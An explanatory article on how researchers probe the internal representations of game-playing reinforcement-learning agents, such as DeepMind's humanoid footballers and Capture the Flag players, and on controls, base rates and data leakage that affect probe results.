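# Probing game-playing agents for what they encode about teammates, opponents and the ball

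## Team-playing agents and what it means to read their representations

Computer programs can learn to play team games by trial and error, without being taught teamwork. A program trained this way may pass the ball or leave it to a better-placed teammate, and people watching will readily say that it knows where the other players are and what they are about to do. Whether they are right depends on what happens inside the program. To investigate, researchers predict facts about the game from the program's internal activity, inspect its estimates of future reward, and change the scene to see whether its play changes.

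Football is the main example. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to play two against two. They concluded that the players show an understanding of "the value of teammates possessing the ball", although no part of the training rewarded a pass. That conclusion can mean several different things, and distinguishing them requires some background on how such players learn.

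### Reinforcement learning with several players

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and its policy, the part of the agent that selects actions, picks one based on what the agent has observed so far. The policies discussed here assign probabilities to actions, and the agent draws one at random according to those probabilities.

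Suppose an agent playing football has the ball in its own half, with two opponents ahead of it in the centre and a teammate free on the right wing. Its observation is a list of numbers describing the scene, its action is a movement of its body over the next fraction of a second, and its reward is a point for a goal. If it kicks the ball out to the wing and the teammate runs on and scores, the point arrives several seconds and dozens of actions after the kick that made it possible.

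To connect the kick with the goal, the training procedure fits a second component, the value function or critic, which is a learned estimate of future reward. In the form that matters here it takes the history $h_t$ (everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$) together with a possible action $a_t$, and approximates

$$Q(h_t, a_t) \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}\Big],$$

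where $r$ is the reward at each later step and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for instance, and steps of 30 milliseconds, a goal five seconds away counts for roughly a fifth of a goal now. If kicks to a free teammate tend to lead to goals, a good critic will give them a higher estimate long before any goal goes in.

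The critic then shapes the policy. Liu and colleagues used a method that builds an improved distribution over actions,

$$q(a \mid h_t) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h_t)\, \exp\big(Q(h_t,a)/\eta\big),$$

and trains the policy to imitate it. Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the current policy and $\eta$ controls how sharply the new distribution favours the actions that the critic rates highly. All this happens in training. During a match the player draws its actions from the policy alone and nothing consults the critic, so a sensible estimate in the critic does not guarantee a sensible kick.

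Other players complicate the agent's task in two ways. First, the outcome of an action depends on what they do, and if they are also learning, the task changes as the agent trains. Many researchers use this to their benefit through self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves or against other agents still in training, so that their opponents improve as they do. The second complication is partial observability, which means the agent receives only some of the facts that determine what will happen next. Our footballer can observe where a defender is standing, but not which of many possible opponents it is facing or whether this one tends to charge at the ball or hang back.

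Other players' past behaviour offers clues about them, but an agent can use those clues only if it has some memory. A recurrent network stores this memory in its hidden state, a vector of numbers that it updates at each step using the previous vector and the latest observation. If a defender charged at the ball ten seconds ago, any trace of that event that still affects the agent's choices must be in the hidden state. Researchers who want to know what an agent has inferred about other players therefore usually start there.

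### The humanoid football environment

Liu and colleagues built their game in a physics simulator. Each of the four players is a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom (separately controllable joint movements) and must run, balance and kick by applying force at its joints. Each player receives an observation and acts every 30 milliseconds, or 1,500 times in a 45-second training match. There are no fouls, handball is legal, and the ball bounces off the edge of the pitch, so play never stops for a throw-in. The pitch size varies from match to match.

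A player's observation covers its own body (joint angles, joint velocities, and readings like those from an accelerometer or gyroscope) and the objects around it. The simulator supplies positions, velocities and orientations directly, so the agents never have to find the ball in an image. It gives these values relative to the player's own body, so a teammate's coordinates change when the player turns, even if the teammate has not moved. The observation gives the exact positions of the ball, the goalposts and the edge of the pitch, but it represents other players only by their hands, feet and pelvis.

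Players cannot send messages or see their teammates' observations or chosen actions, so they must go by what their teammates' bodies do. Real robots face the same constraint. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025), on football between four-legged robots, describes each robot as having to infer the intentions of teammates and opponents without a central coordinator. The task seems to demand this inference, but a trained network might get by with much less, for instance by reacting to where bodies are and how fast they are moving. The reason for looking inside the network is to find out which it does.

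Training had three stages. The researchers first used about an hour and three quarters of motion-capture recordings of human footballers to train a motor module, which converts a short list of numbers (a "motor intention") into human-looking joint movements. They then froze this module and trained agents on four solo drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant fixed target. Agents played football only in the last stage, with a penalty for straying too far from the kinds of movement learned in the drills. The players therefore started the full game with some of the physical skills needed for a pass, though no drill had involved another player.

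The football stage used populations of 16 agents and ran for 80 billion steps, which took six weeks. Each match pitted two agents from the population against each other. At intervals, the training procedure replaced the weakest agent with a copy of another and varied the copy's training settings.

Each team consisted of two copies of a single agent, which shared a network but had separate observations and memories. Neither copy had an assigned role. Each player therefore always trained with a partner that would react as the player itself would in the same situation. Good passing under these conditions may depend on the partner's familiar habits, so it is weak evidence that the agent could anticipate what an unfamiliar teammate would do.

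This stage used four rewards. A player received +1 when its team scored and −1 when it conceded, along with continuous rewards for its speed towards the ball and for the speed of the ball towards the opponents' goal. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave the two continuous rewards a short horizon, and none of the four is given for passing or moving into space. A player earns the reward for approaching the ball only while it is the closer of the two teammates to the ball. Predicting that reward requires some information about which teammate is closer, so an agent has a reason unrelated to passing to encode this information.

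The researchers also trained a version with two extra rewards for teamwork, one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and one for spreading out to control more of the pitch. It played reasonably well but worse overall than the standard version, and the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. The claim about teammates' possession is based on the standard version.

The design of the network matters too. It processes the teammate and the opponents through separate encoders, and an attention mechanism (a component that learns how much weight to give each part of its input) then combines information about pairs of players. The agents therefore did not have to learn that the other three players are one teammate and two opponents, or that relations between players might be worth computing, but they did have to learn how to use those relations. Both the policy and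 the critic then pass their information through an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The critic has a separate output for each of the four rewards, so a researcher can read its estimate for scoring separately from its estimate for running at the ball.

### Four meanings of "encodes"

Liu and colleagues posted their preprint on 25 May 2021, and *Science Robotics* published the study in 2022. *From motor control to embodied intelligence*, Google DeepMind's summary accompanying publication, similarly describes the players' long-term decisions as involving "anticipation of teammates' behaviours". The figures and definitions here come from the preprint.

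Words such as "understanding" and "anticipation" can each refer to several claims that need different evidence. In the earlier example, saying that the player with the ball encodes that the free teammate on the right wing is available for a pass could mean several things.

The fact may simply be present in the input. The observation contains the teammate's coordinates, so in this sense the player has the information before it has learned anything. Facts that can be worked out from the coordinates are present in the same sense, such as whether the teammate is nearer to the ball than the player is. Presence matters mostly when a fact is absent, because training cannot put a fact into the network if neither the current observation nor any earlier one bears on it.

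A fact is decodable when a simple classifier can predict it from the agent's internal activity better than a stated baseline. For example, if a classifier can tell from the hidden state alone whether the teammate is closest to the ball, the network has kept that information in a form that is easy to extract. Liu and colleagues say that an agent has "knowledge" of a feature of the game if a linear classifier can decode it accurately enough from the hidden state, a usage they took from earlier work on the video game Capture the Flag. This definition is workable but much narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. A network may encode a fact without ever using it to choose an action.

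The critic may reflect the fact that the teammate is on the right wing. The evidence would be a higher estimated chance of scoring when the ball is travelling towards the teammate than when it is travelling to the empty left wing. Of the four meanings, this is the closest to the word "value" in the original claim. Unlike decoding, it links the teammate's position to the expectation of a goal. But the critic is used for training and has its own parameters, so the policy that controls the player may have learned only part of what the critic encodes.

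Finally, the policy may use the teammate's position. If the teammate is moved to the left wing and everything else stays the same, a player that passes based on where the teammate is should now tend to kick left. Information counts as used only if altering it changes the actions in the way its meaning predicts. If the player only hesitated or ran differently, the policy would be sensitive to the teammate, but not in the way we would expect if it represented the teammate as someone to pass to. Moving the teammate also changes many things inside the network at once, so this test shows that the teammate's position matters but not which internal signal carries it.

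An agent can fit some of these meanings and not others. A humanoid with a clumsy kick might encode the teammate's position in its hidden state, have a critic that assigns the pass a high value, and still send the ball nowhere useful. Another might pass well using a combination of distances and angles that matches no concept a researcher thought to look for. The claim about "the value of teammates possessing the ball" is most interesting if it holds in both of the last two meanings, so that the critic assigns the pass a high value and the policy makes the pass because of where the teammate is.

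### Linear probes and staged tests

One confusion of vocabulary needs clearing up, because the football study uses the word "probe" for two unrelated procedures.

A linear probe is a small statistical model that a researcher trains after the agent has finished learning. The researcher records many games, saves the agent's hidden state $m_t$ at each step and attaches a label to it, say 1 if the teammate is closest to the ball and 0 if not. The probe then learns a weight for each number in the hidden state and predicts

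$$P(\text{label} = 1) = \sigma(w \cdot m_t + b),$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher checks the predictions on examples that the probe did not see in training. The agent stays frozen throughout, and nothing about its play changes. The model is kept simple on purpose. A powerful classifier could work out for itself, from raw coordinates, who is closest to the ball, and its success would then reveal little about what the agent had computed. A weighted sum has much less room to do that work, although even its successes need comparison with what the same probe can extract elsewhere.

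Liu and colleagues use the term "probe task" for a short game staged to see how the agents behave. Theirs lasts five seconds and closely resembles the running example. A passer starts deep in its own half with the ball close by, a receiver starts near the halfway line on one wing or the other, and two defenders start near the centre. The researchers record whether the passer kicks the ball towards the receiver's side. They also use these starting positions to examine the critic, by varying where the ball is heading and reading off the estimate of scoring, and they use no classifier in either test.

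Failure means different things for a linear probe and for the staged test. If a probe cannot find the teammate's position, the network may have discarded it or may store it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. If the passer kicks the wrong way in the staged test, it may lack the information, have it but prefer to dribble, or have aimed correctly and miskicked. Success can also mislead, but the staged test guards against one crude case by making the receiver equally likely to start on either wing. A player that always kicks to the right will therefore be correct only half the time.

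## Decoding the current state of play from an agent's memory

The football study's linear probes follow a method that an overlapping team at DeepMind had used on a video game three years earlier. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena, then tried to read the state of the game from the agents' memory. The numbers below come from this preprint, which the team later published in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019).

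### The Capture the Flag agents

Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map that changes from match to match. Each team has a base with a flag in it. A player scores by touching the flag in the opponents' base and carrying it home, provided the player's own flag is at base when the player arrives. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. A tagged player who was carrying a flag drops it, and the flag is then "stray" until somebody touches it. To play well, an agent therefore needs to know facts about players who may be on the far side of a maze, such as whether a teammate is already carrying the opponents' flag.

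Memory matters more in Capture the Flag than in the football game, where the simulator supplies every player's position at every step. A Capture the Flag agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel image from its own position 15 times a second. The image doesn't show a teammate who is around a corner. It does show the status of the flags, so an agent that learns to read this display doesn't have to remember everything about them.

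The main agent, For The Win (FTW), has two recurrent networks. One updates its hidden state at every step and the other only once every several steps, which helps the agent retain older information. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 such agents over about 450,000 games and probed the two hidden states together.

### From recorded matches to a score

A linear probe needs saved hidden states and a label for each. The labels come from the game's software, which records the true state of the game, including what the agent cannot see. Jaderberg and colleagues used 4.5 million moments, equivalent to a thousand full matches.

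To label these moments, they wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about flags, bases, teammates and opponents, and asked each one at five points in time, from 20 frames before the saved state to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 labels for each moment. Some labels concern the present, such as whether the agent is carrying the flag, while others concern the past or future, such as whether it has recently seen its teammate or is about to enter the opponents' base.

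The probe described earlier, which turns the hidden state $m_t$ into a probability $p_t = \sigma(w \cdot m_t + b)$, is a logistic regression. Fitting it to the labels $y_t$ (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L(w,b) = -\sum_t c_t \big[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t) \,\big].$$

This sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the "yes" moments and low ones to the "no" moments. Without the factors $c_t$, if a player shoots in only 1% of moments, a probe could keep the sum small by predicting "no" nearly all the time. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore used balanced regression, which sets $c_t$ so that the "yes" moments count as much in total as the "no" moments.

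Probe scores also depend on how the test moments are chosen. Jaderberg and colleagues split their data by match, so no match supplied both training and test moments. Liu and colleagues drew 500,000 moments from 512 football matches and split them at random. Those matches contain only about 750,000 moments, 30 milliseconds apart, so almost every test moment has a training moment within a tenth of a second of it. A probe can then score higher by fitting peculiarities of a particular match, such as the size of the pitch. A linear probe probably gains little from this because it has few weights compared with half a million examples, but the football scores may still be slightly higher than they would be on new matches.

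The two studies also measured success differently. Jaderberg and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher output to a randomly chosen "yes" moment than to a randomly chosen "no" moment. Guessing scores 50%. Liu and colleagues report balanced accuracy,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{"yes" moments classified correctly}}{\text{all "yes" moments}} + \frac{\text{"no" moments classified correctly}}{\text{all "no" moments}}\right).$$

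In the example above, a probe that never predicts a shot would be right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. The measures used for the two games both handle rare events sensibly, but 91% on one is not equivalent to 0.91 on the other, so the two games' scores cannot be compared directly.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same linear probe on the agent's raw observations, joining five consecutive ones so that the probe could work out how fast things were moving. They also trained a small nonlinear network on the hidden state to see whether that state held information a linear probe would miss.

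### What the Capture the Flag probes found

Jaderberg and colleagues compared agents with one another, including a network with random weights, but did not probe the raw pixels. Their headline example is whether both flags are stray. A probe for this scored 91% on the FTW agent's hidden state, against 70% for a baseline agent trained by self-play.

The gap is large but hard to attribute to any one cause. The baseline had a single recurrent network instead of two, always played with and against copies of itself, and learned from the game's standard points system, whereas the FTW agents adjusted their own rewards during training. The standard system gives no points when a teammate picks up a flag, but every FTW agent started training with a positive reward for that event. This reward made it useful for the agent to encode what its teammate was carrying. Jaderberg and colleagues correctly say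 that nobody explicitly trained the agents to model such facts, but the rewards made some of those facts useful to model.

Repeating the analysis at different stages of training showed that facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag. Facts about tagging and about the teammate's situation became decodable later.

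### The football players' hidden state

Liu and colleagues applied the method to yes-or-no features of the current moment. They report 44 features in the text, but the preprint's results table has 39 rows. In 36 of those rows, the linear probe did better on the hidden state than on the raw observations. The selection below includes all three exceptions.

| Feature of the current moment | Linear probe, raw observations | Linear probe, hidden state | Nonlinear probe, hidden state |
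|---|---|---|---|
| Agent closest to ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Teammate closest to ball | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Opponent closest to ball | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Agent shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Pass of 10 metres or more | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Teammate in own half | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Teammate closest to opponents' goal | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Agent on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
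| Teammate intercepting the ball | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Teammate on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Opponent on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

It may seem odd that a probe with access to the positions of the ball and the players scores only 0.62 on whether the teammate is closest to the ball. The reason is that a weighted sum of coordinates cannot compare distances. Put the player at the origin, the ball at $x$ and the teammate at $p$. The teammate is closer to the ball than the player is when

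$$\lVert p - x \rVert^2 < \lVert x \rVert^2, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \lVert p \rVert^2 < 2\, p \cdot x,$$

and both sides of the last inequality multiply coordinates together. To see why this defeats a linear probe, rotate the ball and the teammate half a turn around the player. Every horizontal coordinate changes sign but the distances stay the same, so the right answer does too. Whatever the coordinates contributed to the weighted sum, however, they now contribute with the opposite sign. The average of the two sums is therefore a constant that does not depend on where the ball and teammate are. The probe cannot answer "yes" to both versions of one scene and "no" to both versions of another if the rest of the observation is the same. It can still beat 0.5 because real matches are lopsided; players tend to face the ball, for instance.

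The positions were already in the observation, so the rise in score from 0.62 to 0.84 doesn't come from new information. Somewhere between the observation and the hidden state, the network has combined the positions into a form from which the probe can easily extract the answer. Liu and colleagues report no score for an untrained network, so their results don't show how much of this is due to training.

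There is some evidence that training shaped the result. The two largest improvements in the table are for whether the agent is closest to the ball and whether its teammate is, and the reward for approaching the ball depends on these facts. Information about the teammate's position relative to the goals is much weaker. The probe scores only 0.65 on whether the teammate is the player closest to the opponents' goal, which a human passer would presumably want to know.

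Liu and colleagues sort the features into three groups. They call a feature emphasised if it is easier to decode from the hidden state than from the raw observations, as most are. A feature such as the agent being on the ground is preserved, because it was easy to decode to begin with and stays that way. The features that become harder to decode are de-emphasised, and the clear cases are whether a teammate or an opponent is on the ground. (The third exception, a teammate intercepting the ball, has a standard deviation of at least 0.10 on both scores, so its fall from 0.75 to 0.69 means little.)

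They suggest that a fallen teammate may matter less to the agent's behaviour. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because a probe score measures what the agent's memory holds and cannot show whether the agent acts on it. The nonlinear probe rules out the possibility that the network kept all the information and only stored it in a more complicated form. It reached only 0.81 for the teammate and 0.69 for the opponent, well below the linear probe's scores on the raw observations, so some of the detail has either disappeared or become hard for a small network to find. Still, the teammate score of 0.79 is far above chance, so the agent's memory holds a fair amount of information about whether its teammate has fallen.

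The small standard deviations elsewhere, mostly 0.01 or 0.02, are also limited grounds for confidence. Liu and colleagues obtained them by reshuffling the same recorded moments five times, which shows that the scores depend little on the shuffle but not how much they would vary between separately trained agents.

### Linear against nonlinear decoding

If a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one, the hidden state already encodes the fact in about as simple a form as possible. Liu and colleagues call such a representation efficient, reasoning that the layers that turn the hidden state into an action can then access the fact easily. They found no significant difference between the two probes for any of the four features they tested: the agent being on the ground ($p = 0.90$), the agent being closest to the ball ($p = 0.55$), the teammate being closest to the ball ($p = 0.97$) and shooting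 ($p = 0.09$).

In the full table, the nonlinear probe does significantly better on 16 of the 39 features. Dribbling stands out, with the linear probe scoring 0.65 and the nonlinear one 0.74. Several of the others concern which half of the pitch the ball or the agent is in, or who is closest to a goal. The gaps are usually a few hundredths, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a linear probe recovers most of the information is fair, but the facts with the simplest encoding are mainly those about who is near the ball.

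A low linear score does not mean the information is missing. Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that the hidden state adds almost no information about dribbling beyond the raw observations. A high nonlinear score can mislead in the other direction, because the probe might infer that a player is dribbling from separately stored facts about the ball and the player's feet, even if no part of the agent combines them.

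### Maps of the hidden state

Both studies also drew pictures of the hidden states with t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It places each recorded moment as a dot on a plane, so that moments with similar hidden states end up close together. The algorithm first converts the distances between hidden states into numbers $p_{ij}$, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for all other pairs. It then moves the dots, at positions $z_i$, to minimise

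$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad q_{ij} \propto \frac{1}{1 + \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}.$$

The algorithm uses no labels. The researchers colour the dots afterwards according to what was happening in the game and look for patches of a single colour.

In Capture the Flag, each dot's colour stood for a combination of the flags' status, the room the agent was in and whether it was waiting to return to play after being tagged. The FTW agent's dots formed single-colour patches, while the self-play baseline's were much less orderly, especially with respect to who had the flags. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), an account for general readers, takes the patches as a sign that the agent represents similar game situations in a similar way.

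Liu and colleagues mapped 200,000 moments twice, once from the hidden states and once from the raw observations. They labelled each moment by whether the agent had fallen, who was closest to the ball and whether the ball was near a goal. Only the map of hidden states showed clusters that matched these labels. Moments when the agent was closest to the ball mostly lay apart from those when its teammate was. Moments when the agent had fallen formed a tight cluster, but moments when its teammate had fallen were scattered. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a fallen player nearly always gets up next, while a player whose teammate has fallen may do many things.

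These maps are useful for spotting patterns, but much of what they show has no definite meaning. The formula gives almost no weight to pairs that are far apart in the hidden state, so the distance between two clusters on the page is a poor measure of how different they are. The method also adjusts to how crowded each region is, so cluster size is unreliable too. And there is no held-out test, so a map gives no estimate of a classifier's accuracy.

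Two behaviours can form separate clusters on the map even when a linear probe decodes one of them poorly. In the football study, the clusters for shooting and dribbling do not intersect, from which Liu and colleagues infer that the agent perceives them as different behaviours. Yet dribbling is one of the features that the linear probe decodes worst. This is possible because telling dribbling from shooting is easier than telling dribbling from everything else that happens in a match. A fact can also be perfectly decodable from one direction in the hidden state but leave no visible trace on the map, if other differences between moments are larger.

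The contrast with the raw observations also calls for caution. A football player's observation contains dozens of numbers about its own joints and comparatively few about the ball and other players, so two moments may count as close neighbours mainly because the player's legs were in the same position. The raw observations may therefore lack clusters because so many of the numbers describe the body, even though the information about the game is there.

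### Units that respond to one situation

A linear probe combines all the numbers in the hidden state, but sometimes a single number, called a unit or neuron, is enough to decode a fact about the game. In the FTW agent, Jaderberg and colleagues found a unit that was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. Another responded when an opponent had taken the agent's own flag.

To find such units, they used the simplest possible decision tree, which splits on one unit at one threshold and predicts "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. They fitted it to 450,000 moments from 100 matches against scripted opponents, and called a unit distinctly selective if the tree was right more than 97% of the time. This criterion is too lenient for rare events because it uses ordinary accuracy. If something happens in 2% of moments, a tree that always predicts "no" is right 98% of the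 time and passes. The evidence for the flag-carrying units is stronger, because the study's plots of their activity also show clear differences between the situations.

After about 45,000 games, the information about the teammate's flag was already in the hidden state but spread over many units. Only at around 200,000 games did a single unit carry it. An agent can therefore have decodable information about its teammate before any single unit carries it, and a search for single units earlier in training would have missed that information. The FTW agent ended up with four highly selective units and the self-play baseline with two.

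Jaderberg and colleagues also looked at what drives such a unit by calculating how much its activity would change if each pixel changed slightly. They show one short scene for a unit that encodes whether an opponent is holding a flag. The unit is sensitive at first to the opponent carrying the flag, then two steps later to both opponents. After another two steps, when the carrier has been tagged and the flag is back at base, the unit is sensitive to the on-screen status display instead. In that scene at least, the unit drew on both the sight of other players and the display, which shows directly whether an opponent has the flag.

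The football agents have selective units as well. Liu and colleagues report that thresholding one unit accurately indicates whether the agent is shooting, and thresholding another indicates whether it is on the ground. They compare this to the sparse codes that neuroscientists have found in monkey and human brains, where a few cells respond to a particular thing. The on-the-ground unit is less remarkable because a linear probe on the raw observations already scores 0.98 for that fact, so the network had little left to compute. Both units concern the agent's own body and actions, while the football evidence about teammates comes from probes that combine many units.

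## What a probe's accuracy must be compared with

The football study's linear probe for whether the teammate is closest to the ball scored 0.62 from the raw observations and 0.84 from the hidden state. Liu and colleagues read such a rise as a sign that the agent's representation "has been shaped" to make the fact accessible. That may be right, but a score can also rise because of the network's architecture, how the researchers divided their data, or what else tends to be true when the teammate is near the ball. The football study ran few of the comparisons needed to rule out these explanations.

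### What an untrained network can do

Which player is closest to the ball depends on products of coordinates, which a weighted sum of the coordinates cannot form. With the player at the origin, the ball at $x$ and the teammate at $p$, as before, the quantity to compare between players is $\lVert p \rVert^2 - 2\,p\cdot x$. Almost any nonlinear layer, even one with random weights, will help a linear probe estimate this quantity.

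Suppose each unit in a layer takes a random weighted sum of the teammate's and ball's coordinates and squares it:

$$(a\cdot p + b\cdot x)^2 = (a\cdot p)^2 + 2\,(a\cdot p)(b\cdot x) + (b\cdot x)^2 .$$

The middle term multiplies the teammate's coordinates by the ball's, which the distance comparison needs. If we ignore height, the two positions are four numbers, which have ten pairwise products, counting squares. Ten of these random units are therefore almost always enough for a linear probe to reconstruct $\lVert p \rVert^2 - 2\,p\cdot x$ exactly, even though the layer is untrained.

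Real networks rarely use squaring, so they need more units and get only an approximation. But the football agent's encoders, attention mechanism and LSTM have many nonlinear layers, and the LSTM's gates multiply one signal by another. The same network with random weights would probably do better than 0.62, though Liu and colleagues did not test one.

An untrained-network control would show how much of the rise from 0.62 to 0.84 comes from training and how much from the network's design. The researcher builds a network of the same design with random weights, feeds it the observations recorded from the trained agent's matches, and fits the same probe to its hidden state. The control uses these recordings because an untrained humanoid playing for itself would fall over and encounter different situations. A control score of 0.80 would mean that the network's design accounts for most of the rise,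 and a score of 0.65 would mean that training does.

The study also used its nonlinear probe only on the hidden state, not on the raw observations. If a small network could learn to reach 0.85 from the observations alone, the fact would not be hard to compute, and the agent's hidden state would only reduce how much the probe has to compute.

If the control is a network with random weights, the way those weights are drawn needs specifying. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), a study of language models, offers a useful method, redrawing each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained one. In a recurrent network, the size of the weights affects how long a trace of an old observation survives, so probe accuracy could be lower on a control with badly scaled weights for that reason alone.

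*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) used this kind of control on a policy trained by reward. The network built molecules step by step, and its reward was a standard score for drug-likeness. Linear probes could read size, polarity and other chemical properties from its internal activity, but they could read every property about as well from an untrained network of the same design. Even for drug-likeness, the probe scores for the two networks differed by no more than 0.005. The researchers attributed these results to the way the network takes in atoms and bonds. They examined only one trained network, but a similar explanation could also apply to the football network, which receives its scene already sorted into ball, teammate and opponents.

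Training does make a difference elsewhere. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for individual dimensions that track a concept. One model averaged 0.801 when trained and 0.608 when randomised, and the other two showed similar gaps. The random networks scored above the chance level of 0.5 because similarities between inputs survive a random transformation. Results vary too much across networks to predict the football control's score from them.

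*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test every such finding against a randomised network. It is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper also recommends milder controls, such as re-randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained network. Liu and colleagues already had partly trained agents. After a day of training, their players could run and get up but still crowded round the ball, so probing one of them would show how much of the information about teammates the agents encode before they learn any teamwork.

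The salmon's apparent responses came from running many tests without correcting for their number. Searches for single units that match a label carry the same risk, because trying more units and labels produces more matches by luck. In the football table, 39 comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes at the 5% level should produce about two false differences (a rough calculation that is not in the study). The study reports 16, so luck is unlikely to explain most of them. However, its significance tests treat five reshufflings of the same matches as separate evidence, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

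### Rare events

Shooting is one of the best-decoded features in the football study, with a balanced accuracy of 0.93. When the probe predicts a shot, the chance of one is not necessarily 93%, because it also depends on how common shots are. Liu and colleagues do not report that frequency.

Suppose that shots occupy 1% of moments and that the probe is right 93% of the time on both shots and non-shots. Of 10,000 moments, 100 are shots, and the probe catches 93. It also raises a false alarm on 7% of the other 9,900, which is 693 moments. Only 93 of its 786 alarms are correct, or about 12%. In general, if the event has frequency $f$ and the probe is right on a fraction $s$ of positive cases and $t$ of negative ones, the share of correct alarms is

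$$\frac{s f}{s f + (1-t)(1-f)} .$$

These calculations are illustrative, not results from the study. They also show that two probes with the same balanced accuracy can differ greatly in how often their shot predictions are correct. A probe that correctly identifies 87% of shots and 99% of non-shots has a balanced accuracy of 0.93, and 47% of its shot predictions are correct. If the two rates are swapped, the balanced accuracy is the same, but only 7% of the shot predictions are correct.

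The Capture the Flag study uses the area under the ROC curve, which has the same limitation because it doesn't change with the event's frequency either. This is useful for comparing features, and a score reliably above chance is enough to show that the hidden state carries some information about shooting. But showing that one can tell from the hidden state when the agent is shooting requires the event's frequency and both success rates.

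The gap is smaller for common events. If each of the four players is closest to the ball a quarter of the time, and a probe is right on 84% of both positive and negative cases, then 64% of its predictions that the teammate is closest will be correct.

### Neighbouring moments in training and test sets

Because the football study split its moments at random, many test moments come immediately before or after a training one. The study used three-fold cross-validation, in which two thirds of the sample trains the probe and the rest tests it. About 333,000 moments therefore train the probe at any one time, or 44% of all the moments in the matches. A test moment has one neighbour before it and one after, so the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is

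$$1 - (1 - 0.444)^2 \approx 0.69 .$$

This is calculated from the study's sample sizes, assuming uniform sampling. The raw-observation probe has an extra source of overlap: each of its inputs joins five consecutive observations, so inputs one step apart share four of the five.

The remedy is to put each match entirely in the training set or the test set, as the Capture the Flag study did. With 512 matches, about 341 would go to training and the other 171 to testing. The score then measures the probe's accuracy on matches it wasn't trained on, which is needed to support a general claim about the agent's representation.

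Such overlap, known as leakage, should raise the measured accuracy of a probe with few weights only slightly. In least-squares regression, which is closely related to the football study's probe, the average error on fresh data exceeds the error on training data by roughly $2d\sigma^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of weights, $n$ is the number of independent examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With 500 weights and 333,000 independent examples, for example, the gap is about 0.3% of the noise variance, which is negligible.

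Examples from the same match are not fully independent, because the pitch size and the opponents stay fixed throughout. For facts like these there are only 512 independent examples, one per match, and 500 weights are nearly enough to fit a separate answer to each. Leakage should therefore matter least for labels that change many times in a match, such as who is closest to the ball, and most for labels that hold for long stretches, such as which half the ball is in when one side is dominant.

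The nonlinear probe has more weights than the linear probe, so it can gain more from leakage. Part of its advantage in the football table, including the 0.09 on dribbling, could come from this. Splitting the data by match would show how much of the advantage remains without leakage.

### Slow drift

Neuroscientists have encountered a subtler version of this problem in recordings from animals' brains. Many believed that neurons in the striatum, deep in the brain, encode action values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. In a typical experiment, a rat or monkey chooses repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward change from time to time. The researchers estimate the animal's action values from its choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing correlates with one of the two values.

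Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, applied the standard analysis to simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly from trial to trial and were unrelated to the task. The analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, though just under 10% should have passed the significance threshold. It also classified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value as action-value neurons.

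The test produces false detections because it assumes that trials are independent. Action values change slowly as the animal learns, and the firing rate also drifts slowly. Two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together by chance over many trials, and the test counts each of those trials as separate evidence. Running longer experiments doesn't help. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks of trials, the share of false detections did not fall.

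The activity of real neurons drifts enough to produce false positives. When recordings from a monkey's motor cortex were compared with action values from unrelated simulations, 36% of the neurons passed as encoding those values. In the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, which were not making any choices, 23% of neurons passed.

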